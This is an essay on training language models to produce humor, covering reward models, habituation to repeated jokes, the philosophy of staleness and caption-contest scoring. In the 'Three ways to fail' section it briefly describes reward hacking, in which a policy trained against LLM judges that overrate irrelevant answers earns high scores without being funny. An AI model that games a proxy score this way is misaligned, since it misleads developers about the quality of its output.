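# Optimizing humor and other qualities whose value depends on novelty

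## What makes humor an unusual training target

Humor, surprise and originality are qualities whose value depends on novelty. A joke is funny to a particular audience, and usually less so once that audience has heard it or many like it. The correct answer to a sum, by contrast, is just as useful the millionth time a model gives it. This difference matters because developers improve language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to write their own) by training them to raise a score, and in matters of taste the score stands in for what people like. How funny training can make a model, and how long its audience would keep finding it funny, depends on how the score relates to the people whose tastes it represents.

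The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* uses a line from the film actress Mae West as an example: "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." Suppose three people hear it. The first, who has never heard it before, takes "institution" to mean an established custom, then realizes just after the second half that it can also mean a place where people are locked up. The second heard the line yesterday and knows how it ends. The third is learning English and knows only the first meaning, so to him West has merely repeated herself. No single funniness score would be right for all three.

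### Training on preferences

A program cannot check a joke or a poem the way it can check the answer to a math problem, so developers rely on human preferences for this kind of work, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with such preferences. It helps that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two outputs and picks one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual link between the numbers and the choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

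$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead for $y_1$ means a 73% chance that the annotator picks it, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

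Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model in training, which researchers call the policy (a rule for choosing outputs), produces text; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm makes the high-scoring text more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the policy into strange text where the reward model's scores are mistaken. So developers subtract a penalty for drift:

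$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues show that the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If two jokes start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring joke ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\tau = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$.

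Several methods optimize for the same kind of score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main method in early systems, updates the model in small, limited steps and uses an extra "value" network to stabilize them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to a summary by the publisher Manning, drops that network and judges each output against a group of others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Best-of-n draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used a version of best-of-n in a joke-writing contest for language models. They generated 50 candidates per task, ranked them with a model of human preferences, and came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

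### Incongruity and resolution

Incongruity theory, the dominant account of humor in philosophy and psychology, holds that people laugh at something that violates their expectations. A comedian's set-up builds the expectation and the punch line breaks it. The psychologists Thomas Schultz and Jerry Suls added that the pleasure lies in resolving the violation by finding a second reading in which the odd part makes sense. *Getting the Joke*, a brain-imaging study, describes two similar stages, in which the listener notices that two incompatible readings are active at once and then works out which one fits. The learner of English never gets to the second reading of West's line, while the listener who heard the line yesterday already knows that reading before the sentence starts.

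Researchers disagree about how much humor depends on surprise. *Pleasures of the Mind* lists several authors who consider surprise necessary for enjoying humor. Caleb Warren, Adam Barsky and Peter McGraw, summarizing their research review for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found no evidence that it is either necessary or sufficient. They point out that the writers of *South Park* killed the same character in 78 of the first 79 episodes, and that in controlled studies stand-up routines got more laughter when the punch lines were easier to predict. They propose that people laugh when something seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that an old joke might stay funny because a listener who expects the punch line can still find that it violates ordinary expectations.

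The theory of incongruity and resolution does not by itself imply that a repeated joke must stop being funny, so we need laboratory work on repetition to find out how fast jokes fade. Past exposure can also raise the value of a line. Comedians use "call-backs", lines that refer to a joke from earlier in the show and are funny only to people who heard it. Incongruity and resolution is still good enough as a working theory, because the rival accounts agree with it on the point that matters most for training, which is that funniness depends on the relation between the words and what the listener brings to them.

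### What the usual reward leaves out

The value of a joke is a function $V(y, a, h)$ of the joke $y$, the audience $a$ and the audience's exposure history $h$, meaning what it has already seen and heard. The usual reward $r(x, y)$ is a fixed function of the prompt $x$ and the output $y$, and does not include $a$ or $h$.

Liu and colleagues identify two assumptions that remove $a$ and $h$. The standard preference model assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, so there is no $a$. Many training methods also treat prompts as independent and reward each output without regard to what came before, so there is no $h$. The thousandth telling of West's line then earns as much as the first. In the lecture, Lambert makes the related complaint that preferences drift during and after labeling, while developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

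In principle, $r(x, y)$ could equal $V$, because the prompt can include a description of the listener and a list of every joke they have heard. But a reward model can learn the effect of $h$ only from data in which $h$ varies, and the usual data are first-exposure ratings, which come from people encountering the item for the first time. Pairwise comparisons make the effect even harder to learn. If an audience tires of all of a model's jokes to the same degree, it will still pick the same winner from every pair, so a reward model fitted to those picks will not reflect the change.

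### How much depends on the listener

The size of the audience's part is measurable. Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg (2022), in *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement*, ran five studies for the journal *Psychological Science*, with analysis plans filed in advance and samples from 118 to 54,905 people. The raters were website visitors, students and paid online workers, and the material ran from funny words and written jokes to memes and videos. The researchers split each rating into parts:

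$$\text{rating} = \text{mean} + \text{joke} + \text{listener} + (\text{joke} \times \text{listener}) + \text{noise}$$

The joke's part is how much more or less funny listeners overall find it than the average joke. The listener's part is how readily that person laughs in general. The interaction is how much more or less that person likes the joke than the other two parts would predict.

Listeners explained more of the variation in funniness ratings than jokes did, and the interaction between listener and joke explained the most. A top rating is therefore better evidence of a generous rater than of a good joke. Rosenbusch reports in a short summary, *Why do people laugh?*, that if one rater gave an item 10, a randomly chosen second rater also gave it 10 with probability .11, while the first rater gave another randomly chosen item 10 with probability .41.

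Some of the interaction may be noise. A person who rates a joke once might be showing a lasting taste or a passing mood, and *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, which faces the same problem with voices, notes that measuring private taste takes at least two sets of ratings from each rater. Rosenbusch and Visser (2023), in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, had 407 people rate the same ten items twice, mostly four to seven days apart. The two ratings correlated at only 0.49. (The second time round the raters also knew the jokes already, so repetition may have had some part in that.)

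The joke itself also matters. Across two studies with nearly 11,000 participants, Rosenbusch and Visser found that other people's ratings of a joke predicted a new listener's reaction better than any personality measure. They therefore softened the earlier advice, recommending that people consider the audience's past ratings first but still use the joke's average rating. In their illustration, a joke that would amuse 60 of 100 contacts has 60:40 odds of amusing a random one, and knowing a good deal about the contacts raises the odds to about 76:24.

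For a universal score the interaction is the awkward part. A listener who laughs at everything does no harm to a ranking of jokes, because that person's generosity raises all of them together. Fit changes the ranking itself from one person to the next. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), a paper on personalized AI agents, gives a formula for the cost. Let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers joke 1 to joke 2. A system that must make the same choice for everybody can satisfy at best

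$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\; 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u]\big)$$

of its listeners, while one that knows who is listening can reach $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_u, 1-z_u)]$. Say 60% of an audience prefers joke 1 with probability 0.9 and the other 40% prefers it with probability 0.2. The shared choice is joke 1, and it matches the listener's preference 62% of the time. Choosing by listener gets 86%. More data on average taste would not close that gap, since the 62% already assumes perfect knowledge of the average.

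Audiences share some taste in jokes, but not enough for one audience's preferences to stand in for everyone's. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a preference model on Reddit votes, and it picked the winning joke in 83% of Reddit pairs. On two other collections of human judgments it was right only 52% and 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on one of those collections, the choices of paid assessors, transferred better, scoring 72% on Reddit and 66% on the third collection. Features such as a clear punch line mattered in all three.

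Reward models that condition on the user are a partial answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who likes formal replies and one who likes casual ones. A shared reward gives both styles about the same score and satisfies neither user. In the method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, each user $u$ has a reward $r_u(x, y)$ that applies personal weights to a small set of reward directions shared by all users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) works from a handful of the user's past choices. It also reports a problem with reward models that simply read those choices as context. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the choices described a person with opposite tastes, the scores barely changed.

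These methods supply $a$ but not $h$, because they treat past choices as evidence of what the user likes, not as a record of what the user has already had enough of. With the weights fixed, $r_u(x, y)$ is the same on the fiftieth hearing as on the first. Statistical models can include the missing term. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a study of how people rate images, models exposure as a separate effect that can vary by viewer and by image.

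Creativity and surprise also depend on what came before. *CLIN* (2026), a method for evaluating short Persian literary texts, follows the philosopher Margaret Boden in treating originality as novelty relative to a reference set, which may be a whole culture's output or one writer's earlier work. The same text can therefore be more original relative to one set than another. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people rated metaphors on criteria that included avoiding familiar comparisons and surprising the reader, both of which depend on what the reader has read before. Novelty alone does not make a text creative, just as an unresolved incongruity does not make a joke. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers, about 91% of the expressions with the rarest word sequences were not judged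 creative.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose a developer trains a policy to tell jokes, and after some weeks of rising scores, users laugh no more than before. It helps to distinguish the proxy score, which the scorer assigns, from the true value, which is what the intended audience would actually feel.

The scorer used in training may misjudge what people find funny. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared people with LLM judges, language models prompted to grade outputs, on oogiri, a Japanese game of improvised funny answers. People found irrelevant answers unfunny, but the LLM judges systematically overrated them. A policy trained against such a judge could get high scores with irrelevant answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call it overoptimization when training keeps raising a proxy score after the true value has stopped rising.

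Another possibility is saturation, where the scorer is accurate and the quality has a ceiling. West's line, for example, may have a best wording. Once a policy has found it, further search cannot make the line funnier, so an accurate score will level off.

Alternatively, the audience may have changed. The scorer's ratings are still accurate for people new to the jokes, but the users have now heard hundreds of them. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for the weakening of one person's response through repeated exposure. When a message or style loses its effect across a whole audience, the term is "wear-out".

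A developer can distinguish between a bad scorer, a tired audience and jokes that have reached their ceiling by testing the latest jokes on both newcomers and regular users. If the jokes score high but newcomers don't find them funny, that suggests a bad scorer. If newcomers laugh and regular users don't, the regular users have tired of the jokes. If both groups laugh as much as ever but the score has stopped rising, the jokes have probably reached their ceiling. Collecting new labels from fresh annotators can repair a bad scorer, but it won't reveal a tired audience, because most fresh annotators haven't heard the jokes before.

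## How amusement fades with repetition

Regular users who have stopped laughing at a model's jokes might laugh again after a week without them, or they might never find those jokes funny again. They might even be tired of jokes they haven't heard yet. The outcome depends on how habituation works, which psychologists have studied for decades, though mostly in reflexes and fears. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* describes the literature on the habituation of feelings as fairly small and mainly about unpleasant stimuli, since it grew out of a treatment for phobias. So the general rules are well established, but fewer experiments have tested them on jokes.

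### The rules of habituation

When someone meets the same stimulus repeatedly, the response shrinks, usually along a negative exponential curve, so the largest drops come early. Richard Thompson and William Spencer included this rule in their classic 1966 list of the characteristics of habituation, and Florida State University's course handout *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces part of that list. Rankin and colleagues published a ten-item update in *Habituation revisited* (2009). If the rule holds for Mae West's line about marriage, the second telling loses more of the laugh than the tenth, and the laugh eventually settles at some low level.

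After a break from the stimulus, the response recovers, at least in part. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* offers a reason why the recovery is often incomplete. Recent presentations of a stimulus leave an after-effect that fades with time, but the setting in which it appeared also acts as a reminder whenever one returns there, however long the gap. If jokes work this way, a guest who has heard West's line too often at one dinner table would enjoy it again sooner at another.

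Habituation to one stimulus also generalizes to others. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives this older wording of the rule, while Rankin and colleagues emphasized that the loss of response is partly specific to the stimulus that caused it. These are compatible, but the proportions matter to a comedian, because the more the loss generalizes, the more one stale pun can spoil the next, even if the next one is new.

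After people have stopped responding to one stimulus, a different and usually strong one can restore some of their response to the original. Psychologists call this dishabituation. For example, if a waiter dropped a tray, the audience might laugh again at a routine they had stopped laughing at. The effect would weaken each time the waiter did it.

Several of the remaining rules have counterparts in comedy. Repetitions weaken the response more when they are close together. Weak stimuli fade faster than strong ones, and very strong ones may not fade noticeably at all. Repeating a stimulus after the response has bottomed out still delays recovery. By that rule, if someone keeps telling a joke that no longer gets a laugh, it will take longer to become funny again.

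*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) argues that rewards follow these rules too. Most theorists of reinforcement have implicitly treated a reward as equally effective every time, as does a developer who scores jokes with a fixed $r(x, y)$. Lloyd and colleagues studied animals that would work to switch on a light. The animals slowed down within a session, and they sometimes responded less when the light came more often. Satiety can't be the reason, because looking at a light doesn't make an animal full. The researchers propose a scale of rewards, from food and water, which lose their effect slowly, to mild sights and sounds, which lose it quickly. They count smiles and praise among the fast-fading rewards, and jokes presumably belong near them.

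Jokes can also fade for a reason other than habituation. A pun may stop being funny after one hearing because the listener has nothing left to work out. Habituation weakens with rest even if the listener remembers the stimulus well, but a punch line becomes surprising again only if the listener forgets it. An unrelated interruption, such as a dropped tray, might reverse habituation, but it won't make anyone forget a punch line. Animal researchers have a similar problem with food, since an animal that stops working for it may just be full. Lloyd and colleagues recommend checking whether a change of reward or an unrelated interruption gets the animal to work again, because neither should help if the animal is full. The same two checks would work for jokes.

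### Experiments with repeated jokes

Hollingworth (1911), in *Judgments of the Comic*, ran one of the earliest experiments on how amusement fades with repetition. Ten women studying psychology at Barnard College sorted 39 typed jokes into ten piles, from funniest to least funny, once a week for five weeks. The average card was in pile 5.5 in the first week and pile 6.2 in the fifth. More than half of that decline in funniness came between the second and third weeks, which isn't what we'd expect from the exponential rule.

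The measured drop was less than one pile, but the method hid much of whatever loss there was. The students had to use all ten piles every time, so a student who found the whole pack half as funny as before could still have sorted it the same way. Hollingworth noticed this and concluded that the jokes that kept their place had probably become less funny too. Pairwise comparisons used as training data have the same weakness.

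Sorting does show which jokes fade faster than others. About half of the cards stayed roughly where they started, while others moved steadily up or down from week to week. Ten other people had voted on each joke's type, and the type was related to the direction the joke moved. The falling ("waning") jokes were puns, witticisms, sharp retorts, caricatures and jokes about occupations. The rising ("waxing") ones were naive remarks, like the things children say, and mishaps that people bring on themselves. Hollingworth's explanation was that a pun works by tricking the listener, who won't be tricked again, while somebody else's blunder is a spectacle that can be watched twice. Jokes in which another character had engineered the mishap combined trick and spectacle, and tended to stay put.

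The "waxing" jokes may not have become funnier. The jokes as a whole were becoming less funny, so one could rise in the ranking just by declining more slowly than the others. Hollingworth could conclude that some jokes had become funnier with familiarity only by assuming that the students' standard of funniness had stayed the same for five weeks, which it probably hadn't, because they were bored.

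The changes don't seem to have been all noise, though. Students whose sortings shifted most from week to week tended to agree best with the group average (the correlation between consistency and agreement was −0.49), as one would expect if the jokes were changing for everybody in similar ways. Ten students are too few to settle the question, but the result gives some support to the suspicion that repetition contributed to the weak agreement Rosenbusch and Visser found when people rated the same jokes twice.

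In the last week, Hollingworth encouraged the students by telling each of them that this was the final sorting. The jokes as a whole still became less funny to them, but those that had been fading now faded more slowly. This looks a little like dishabituation, in which a different stimulus, here the good news, partly restores a response that repetition has weakened. But the students could equally have been in a better mood because the experiment was almost over.

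Whether people listen alone or in a group also affects how amusement fades. In a 1979 experiment, 64 undergraduates heard 25 "bloopers" twice, half of them alone and half in groups of 12 to 17, and some hearings included recorded laughter. The students rated how much they smiled, how amused they felt and how funny the material objectively was. Ratings fell on the second hearing more often in groups than among solitary listeners. Among solitary listeners, only the smiling ratings fell, and only when the second hearing had no recorded laughter. An annotator asked "Is this funny?" may therefore answer differently from one asked "Did you smile?", and the difference seems to emerge with repetition.

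In *The Cognitive Psychology of Humour in Written Puns*, Boylan (2018) found that people's ratings of puns fell when they read the same ones repeatedly during an experiment. This seems to conflict with a separate study in which people gave higher ratings to puns they already knew beforehand, a strong association that Boylan hadn't expected.

There is a dull explanation that may account for much of this. People pass on good puns and forget bad ones, so a pun that a reader has met before is likely to be a better pun than average. In the repetition study the pun stayed the same and only the number of readings changed, which makes it the better guide to what repetition does. Boylan has a more interesting explanation, which is that familiar puns amuse by another route. With unfamiliar puns, ratings rose with the distance in meaning between the pun's two ideas, as the theory of incongruity and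 resolution would suggest. With familiar puns that relation disappeared. There, the people who came up with more associations to the two ideas found the puns funnier. On this account someone who already knows the answer can still enjoy thinking around it. (It's also possible that people think longer about puns they like.)

In *Brain hemodynamic activity during viewing and re-viewing of comedy movies*, Jääskeläinen, Pajula and colleagues (2016) had 20 volunteers watch three clips from Charlie Chaplin films, each about five minutes long, twice in a brain scanner. Another 18 people watched the clips twice outside the scanner and rated how funny they were every 15 seconds, from 1 to 10. These raters found the same moments funny both times, but significantly less funny the second time, in all three clips. In the scanned volunteers, humor-related activity fell on the second viewing in the striatum,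 which is involved in reward, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex and other areas. The researchers found no area where it rose. They couldn't rule out that some of the drop reflected a general loss of novelty rather than a change specific to humor.

The ratings matter more here than the scans. With repetition, the same moments were still funny, but less so, and a ranking of the moments would show little of that decline.

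In *The effect of elements of humor formation and repetition on humor response*, twenty people evaluated 21 still cartoons in a scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area in the striatum, decreased as the cartoons were repeated. The effect of repetition there also depended on the elements of each cartoon's humor, which is a second sign, after Hollingworth's piles, that jokes don't all go stale at the same rate. Brain activity is indirect evidence about amusement, and the Chaplin ratings are better evidence because people reported the amusement itself.

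### When earlier exposure makes a joke funnier

However, some experiments found that seeing part of a joke in advance can make it funnier. Topolinski published them in 2014, and the magazine Discover reprinted the abstract. People found a joke funnier if they had seen important nouns from its punch line fifteen minutes or one minute before reading it, but less funny if they had seen them immediately before. Seeing words from the beginning of the joke a minute ahead made no difference.

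Topolinski's explanation is processing fluency, the ease and speed with which a person takes something in. Getting a joke involves a small insight, and the insight feels better when it comes easily. A word is easier to process if the reader saw it a minute ago. One experiment ruled out the possibility that readers had guessed the punch line in advance. In another, Topolinski changed the typeface instead of showing words early, and found the same benefit from easier reading.

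Newer work supports the idea. *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports four experiments by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz with 999 participants. When the researchers washed out the colors and exposure of internet memes, people found them 0.65 points less funny on a scale from 0 to 6. When choosing between two punch lines with similar content, people picked the rhyming or alliterating one 76% of the time. In the other two experiments, people found alliterating nicknames funnier than other nicknames, apparently because they seemed to fit better. People didn't find the alliterating nicknames more harmless, which is evidence against the idea that ease makes a joke funnier by making it seem less harmful.

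These experiments show that previous exposure helps by making things easier to take in. They don't show that hearing a joke twice makes it funnier, because Topolinski's readers had seen only a few of the words beforehand and still had the joke itself to discover. A second telling of the whole joke is also easier to take in, but the listener already knows the surprise.

Comedians repeat things on purpose. Jyotsna Vaid, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, tested the "rule of three", the idea that a joke is funniest when exactly two repetitions come before the punch line. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, Vaid found support for it only when each repetition shifted the meaning a little further. Running gags tend to follow this pattern. The writers of *South Park* kept finding new ways to kill the same character, so the audience expected the death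 but didn't know how it would happen.

### Berlyne's inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed an upside-down U-shaped curve relating liking to novelty, which might reconcile all this. In his account, people get little pleasure from what is completely familiar, the most from what is moderately new, and less again from things so new that they are confusing or unpleasant. Gibson (2019), in *An Introduction to the Psychology of Humor*, draws a similar curve relating a person's arousal to their response to humorous events, based on the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908.

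Every repetition makes an item less novel and so moves it to the left along the curve. Let $N(n)$ be an item's novelty after $n$ exposures and $L(N)$ how much people like something of that novelty. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dn} = L'(N)\,N'(n), \qquad N'(n) < 0$$

Repetition can increase liking only where $L'(N)$ is negative, which means for items that start out too novel. Liking for those items should rise for a while and then fall, while liking for all others should fall from the start. Liking should not fall and then rise unless people get a rest in between.

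Hollingworth's results fit this curve badly. The curve implies that strange or complicated jokes should be the most likely to gain from familiarity. But the jokes that gained were children's remarks and people falling over, which are among the easiest to follow, while puns and clever retorts, which take more working out, became less funny. Hollingworth's own explanation, that some jokes trick the listener and others just offer something to look at, fits the results better.

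Topolinski's results fit the curve. If a joke starts slightly too novel, seeing some of its words a while earlier could bring it to the peak, and seeing them right before could make it too familiar. But a clearer typeface also made jokes funnier, and it doesn't change what the reader has seen before. The curve could explain this if "novelty" included being hard to read, but with a definition that loose and a peak that can be anywhere, it would fit almost any result.

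Repetition seems to be better understood as having two opposing effects on amusement. It makes a joke easier to take in, which increases amusement, and it uses up the joke's surprise, which reduces it. If the first effect comes early and the second builds more slowly, amusement rises and then falls in an inverted U. If one hearing uses up the surprise, as with a pun, amusement only falls. On this view, Berlyne's curve describes some jokes but not all. The two-effect account also has a weakness, because no experiment here measured ease and surprise separately while people heard whole jokes repeatedly.

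### One joke or a whole form

A person can tire of a single joke or of a whole type of joke, such as knock-knock jokes. The experiments on repeated jokes mostly concern the first, since Hollingworth's students and Chaplin's viewers encountered exactly the same material each time.

Familiarity with a form of humor may make it funnier. Gorenz and Schwarz found that people who often look at memes rated the memes in the study as easier to process and funnier, and Kara-Yakoubian reports that ease of processing accounted for about half of the link. Someone who knows the format doesn't need to work out how to read it. But as with Boylan's familiar puns, people may look at more memes because they already find them funny.

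*Teaching comprehension of double‐meaning jokes to young children* gives a small example of individual jokes becoming less funny even as a child gets better at understanding the form. The researchers taught four children how such jokes work, and all four could then understand new ones. But one of them, Phil, told the experimenter, "I've already heard that one," and he often rated repeated jokes as less funny and took longer to smile or laugh at them.

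Work on food shows the same split between the item and the category. Lloyd and colleagues describe experiments by Leonard Epstein's group in which people worked less for a food as they received more of it, then worked harder again when a different food arrived. Therapists who use rewards have similarly learned from experience to let patients choose from a menu, because varied rewards keep working longer than a single one. By analogy, a comedian can keep an audience amused by moving from puns to stories to impressions. But the analogy doesn't establish how different the next joke needs to be, or whether a new pun is different enough.

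An experiment could test whether people tire of one kind of joke or of jokes in general. One group would hear a long run of new puns, followed by another new pun and a new joke of a quite different kind. A comparison group would hear only the last two jokes. If the first group finds only the last pun less funny than the comparison group does, they have tired of puns. If they find both jokes less funny by the same amount, they have tired of jokes in general, or of the experiment. This matters for a model that never repeats itself word for word, because its users could still tire of it if everything it writes has the same structure. Advertisers have a related worry about wear-out.

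### Is a stale joke still funny?

Suppose a listener has heard West's line fifty times and no longer feels anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the line has stopped being funny for that listener or the listener has only lost the ability to respond to it. The answer affects what a rating of funniness should measure.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think a repeated joke is as funny as ever, even when it amuses us less. *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that in their theory something is funny if amusement would be a fitting response to it, whether or not it makes people laugh. They apply this to repetition in *Demystifying Sensibilities* (2010), and Walker goes through the argument in *Adducing Seminal Works of Korsgaard and Williams*. A person's sense of humor is a "sensibility", a fairly stable set of facts about them that explains most of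 what amuses them, but any single reaction may fail to reflect it. Someone in a bad mood might wrongly conclude that a comedy isn't funny, then change their mind when they notice the mood. People don't usually make this mistake with repetition, because the cause is so obvious that they allow for it without thinking.

D'Arms and Jacobson point out that people tell their friends jokes that no longer amuse them, though nobody would serve friends a stale cake because it used to taste delicious. This doesn't show that a joke stays funny in itself, because a joke goes stale only for the people who have heard it, while a stale cake is stale for everyone at the table. Telling the joke to friends who haven't heard it makes just as much sense if funniness always depends on the audience and what it has heard before.

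The bloopers are better evidence for D'Arms and Jacobson's view. People who listened alone smiled less the second time but rated the material just as funny, so people can and do separate the judgment from the reaction. Hollingworth's piles are harder to reconcile with their claim that we can learn nothing about our values from the tendency of amusement to fade. If amusement at puns fades quickly and amusement at human folly doesn't, the difference is evidence about the jokes, and many people would say that a joke they can enjoy for years is a better joke. D'Arms and Jacobson could reply that lasting well is a separate merit from being funny.

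Elijah Millgram takes the opposite view, that our pattern of reactions determines what is funny. On his view, when a joke has been told too many times and we no longer laugh, we are right to say that it isn't funny anymore. This fits how people talk, but it makes it hard to explain why someone who is bored with West's line would still defend it as a good joke.

In the essay *That Joke Isn't Funny Anymore*, Kieran Setiya disagrees with both sides because repetition is itself a comic technique. Setiya's main example is the stand-up comedian Stewart Lee, who spends five minutes on a feeble joke in which a comedian hears that an audience member is "in oil" and asks whether they are a sardine. Lee finds a surprising amount to say about why the joke isn't good, and by the end it has become much funnier. Treating repetition as interference with the sense of humor leaves out a large part of comedy.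 In *When Is a Joke not a Joke?*, Bennett (2016) also cites Lee as an example of what Bennett calls the "silly irresistibility" of comic repetition. Setiya admits that the technique doesn't always work, and finds one six-minute stretch of a later show almost unwatchable.

Lee's joke seems to get worse and then better without a rest, which is the one pattern that Berlyne's curve doesn't allow. One objection is that Lee is telling several different jokes in nearly the same words. Setiya agrees, arguing that a joke includes its context, so the sardine joke on its tenth appearance is no longer the joke it was on its first. The original joke stays funny forever, but nobody who has heard it can hear that joke again. Setiya finds something sad in this, and thinks other philosophers have missed it when they contrast the fading of amusement with the fading of grief.

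The three positions differ on the role of the history $h$ in $V(y, a, h)$. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that it doesn't affect how funny a joke is, but can interfere with the listener's response. Millgram holds that it does affect how funny the joke is. Setiya includes it in $y$, so a joke with a new history counts as a new joke. D'Arms and Jacobson also deny that anyone can say what makes amusement fitting without referring to people's responses. Berker (2025) challenges this in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, suggesting that such an account may be possible. If Berker is right, funniness might not depend on listeners' reactions at all, let alone on how often they have heard the joke.

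These philosophers can all agree that West's line, told straight, gets less of a laugh the fiftieth time than the first. They disagree about whether to call this a loss of funniness. For an anthology of great jokes, an editor can side with D'Arms and Jacobson and rely on ratings from people hearing each joke for the first time. But whichever philosopher is right, anyone who has to amuse the same people every day needs to know what they will feel tomorrow.

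## How funniness and creative quality are scored

To predict how an audience will react to a joke, developers start from how people have reacted to other jokes. The largest public record of such reactions comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon contest, in which readers submit about 6,000 captions and other readers rate them online. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 of these contests.

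### From votes to a score

One of the magazine's cartoons shows an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reader's caption for it: "Could you please pass me a cow?" Voters rate captions like this as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3, and a caption's score is its average rating.

Zhang and colleagues report low average scores of 1.21 for all captions and 1.82 for the ten best in each contest. An average of 1.82 means that "unfunny" votes outnumber "funny" votes by 18 percentage points, even though the top ten are chosen from thousands of captions.

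The website can't collect hundreds of votes on every caption, so it uses a bandit algorithm to choose which captions to show. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing a row of them has to divide the money between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the standard version, the website shows the caption $x$ with the highest value of

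$$\hat\mu_x + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N_x^2)}{N_x}}$$

where $\hat\mu_x$ is the caption's average so far and $N_x$ is its number of votes. The second term gives captions with few votes the benefit of the doubt. A caption averaging 1.2 after 85 votes gets 1.2 + 0.49 = 1.69, and one averaging 1.8 after 821 votes gets 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99, so the website keeps showing the second. Those vote counts are realistic. The top 5% of captions receive 821 votes on average and the bottom half about 85. This is an efficient way to find a winner, though it leaves the scores of bad captions less precise than those of good ones.

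The averages can't be the reward in training because newly generated captions have no votes. Developers need a reward model that can score new captions, and they usually fit it to pairs. Zhang and colleagues paired captions for the same cartoon whose averages were at least three standard deviations apart. (They presumably mean the uncertainty in the averages, since individual votes on a three-point scale vary too much for a gap that size.) They then used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two captions' scores, $r(A) - r(B)$, into the probability that A beats B. The same formula can also turn choices into score differences. If 60 of 100 people prefer caption A to caption B, then $r(A) - r(B) = \ln(60/40) = 0.41$. If B beats C by the same margin, A's score is 0.81 higher than C's, and A should win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. To fit a reward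 model, developers adjust it to minimize the penalty $-\log P(\text{winner beats loser})$ over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point higher.

The score doesn't show why A won 60 votes. Everyone might slightly prefer A and pick it six times out of ten, or 60 people might always prefer A while the other 40 always prefer B. A's lead is 0.41 either way, but in the second case, someone performing for those 40 people should tell B.

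### How well judges match the crowd

Zhang and colleagues tested which judges they could trust by pairing a caption from a contest's top ten with one ranked 1,000 to 1,009 and counting how often each judge picked the higher-ranked one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both captions are usually decent, since rank 1,000 out of about 6,000 is still in the top fifth.

Paid crowd workers picked the higher-ranked caption only 61% of the time. The researchers asked them which caption was funniest, not which one most voters had liked, so someone with unusual taste who answered honestly would often be marked wrong. Much of the variation in funniness ratings comes from the fit between joke and listener, so one person's choice should often differ from the average of hundreds of people. The 61% therefore doesn't show that the workers were bad at the task. Versions of GPT-4 scored between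 60% and 67% on the same kind of pair. Where they beat the workers, it was probably because their choices were closer to average taste, not because they had a better sense of humor.

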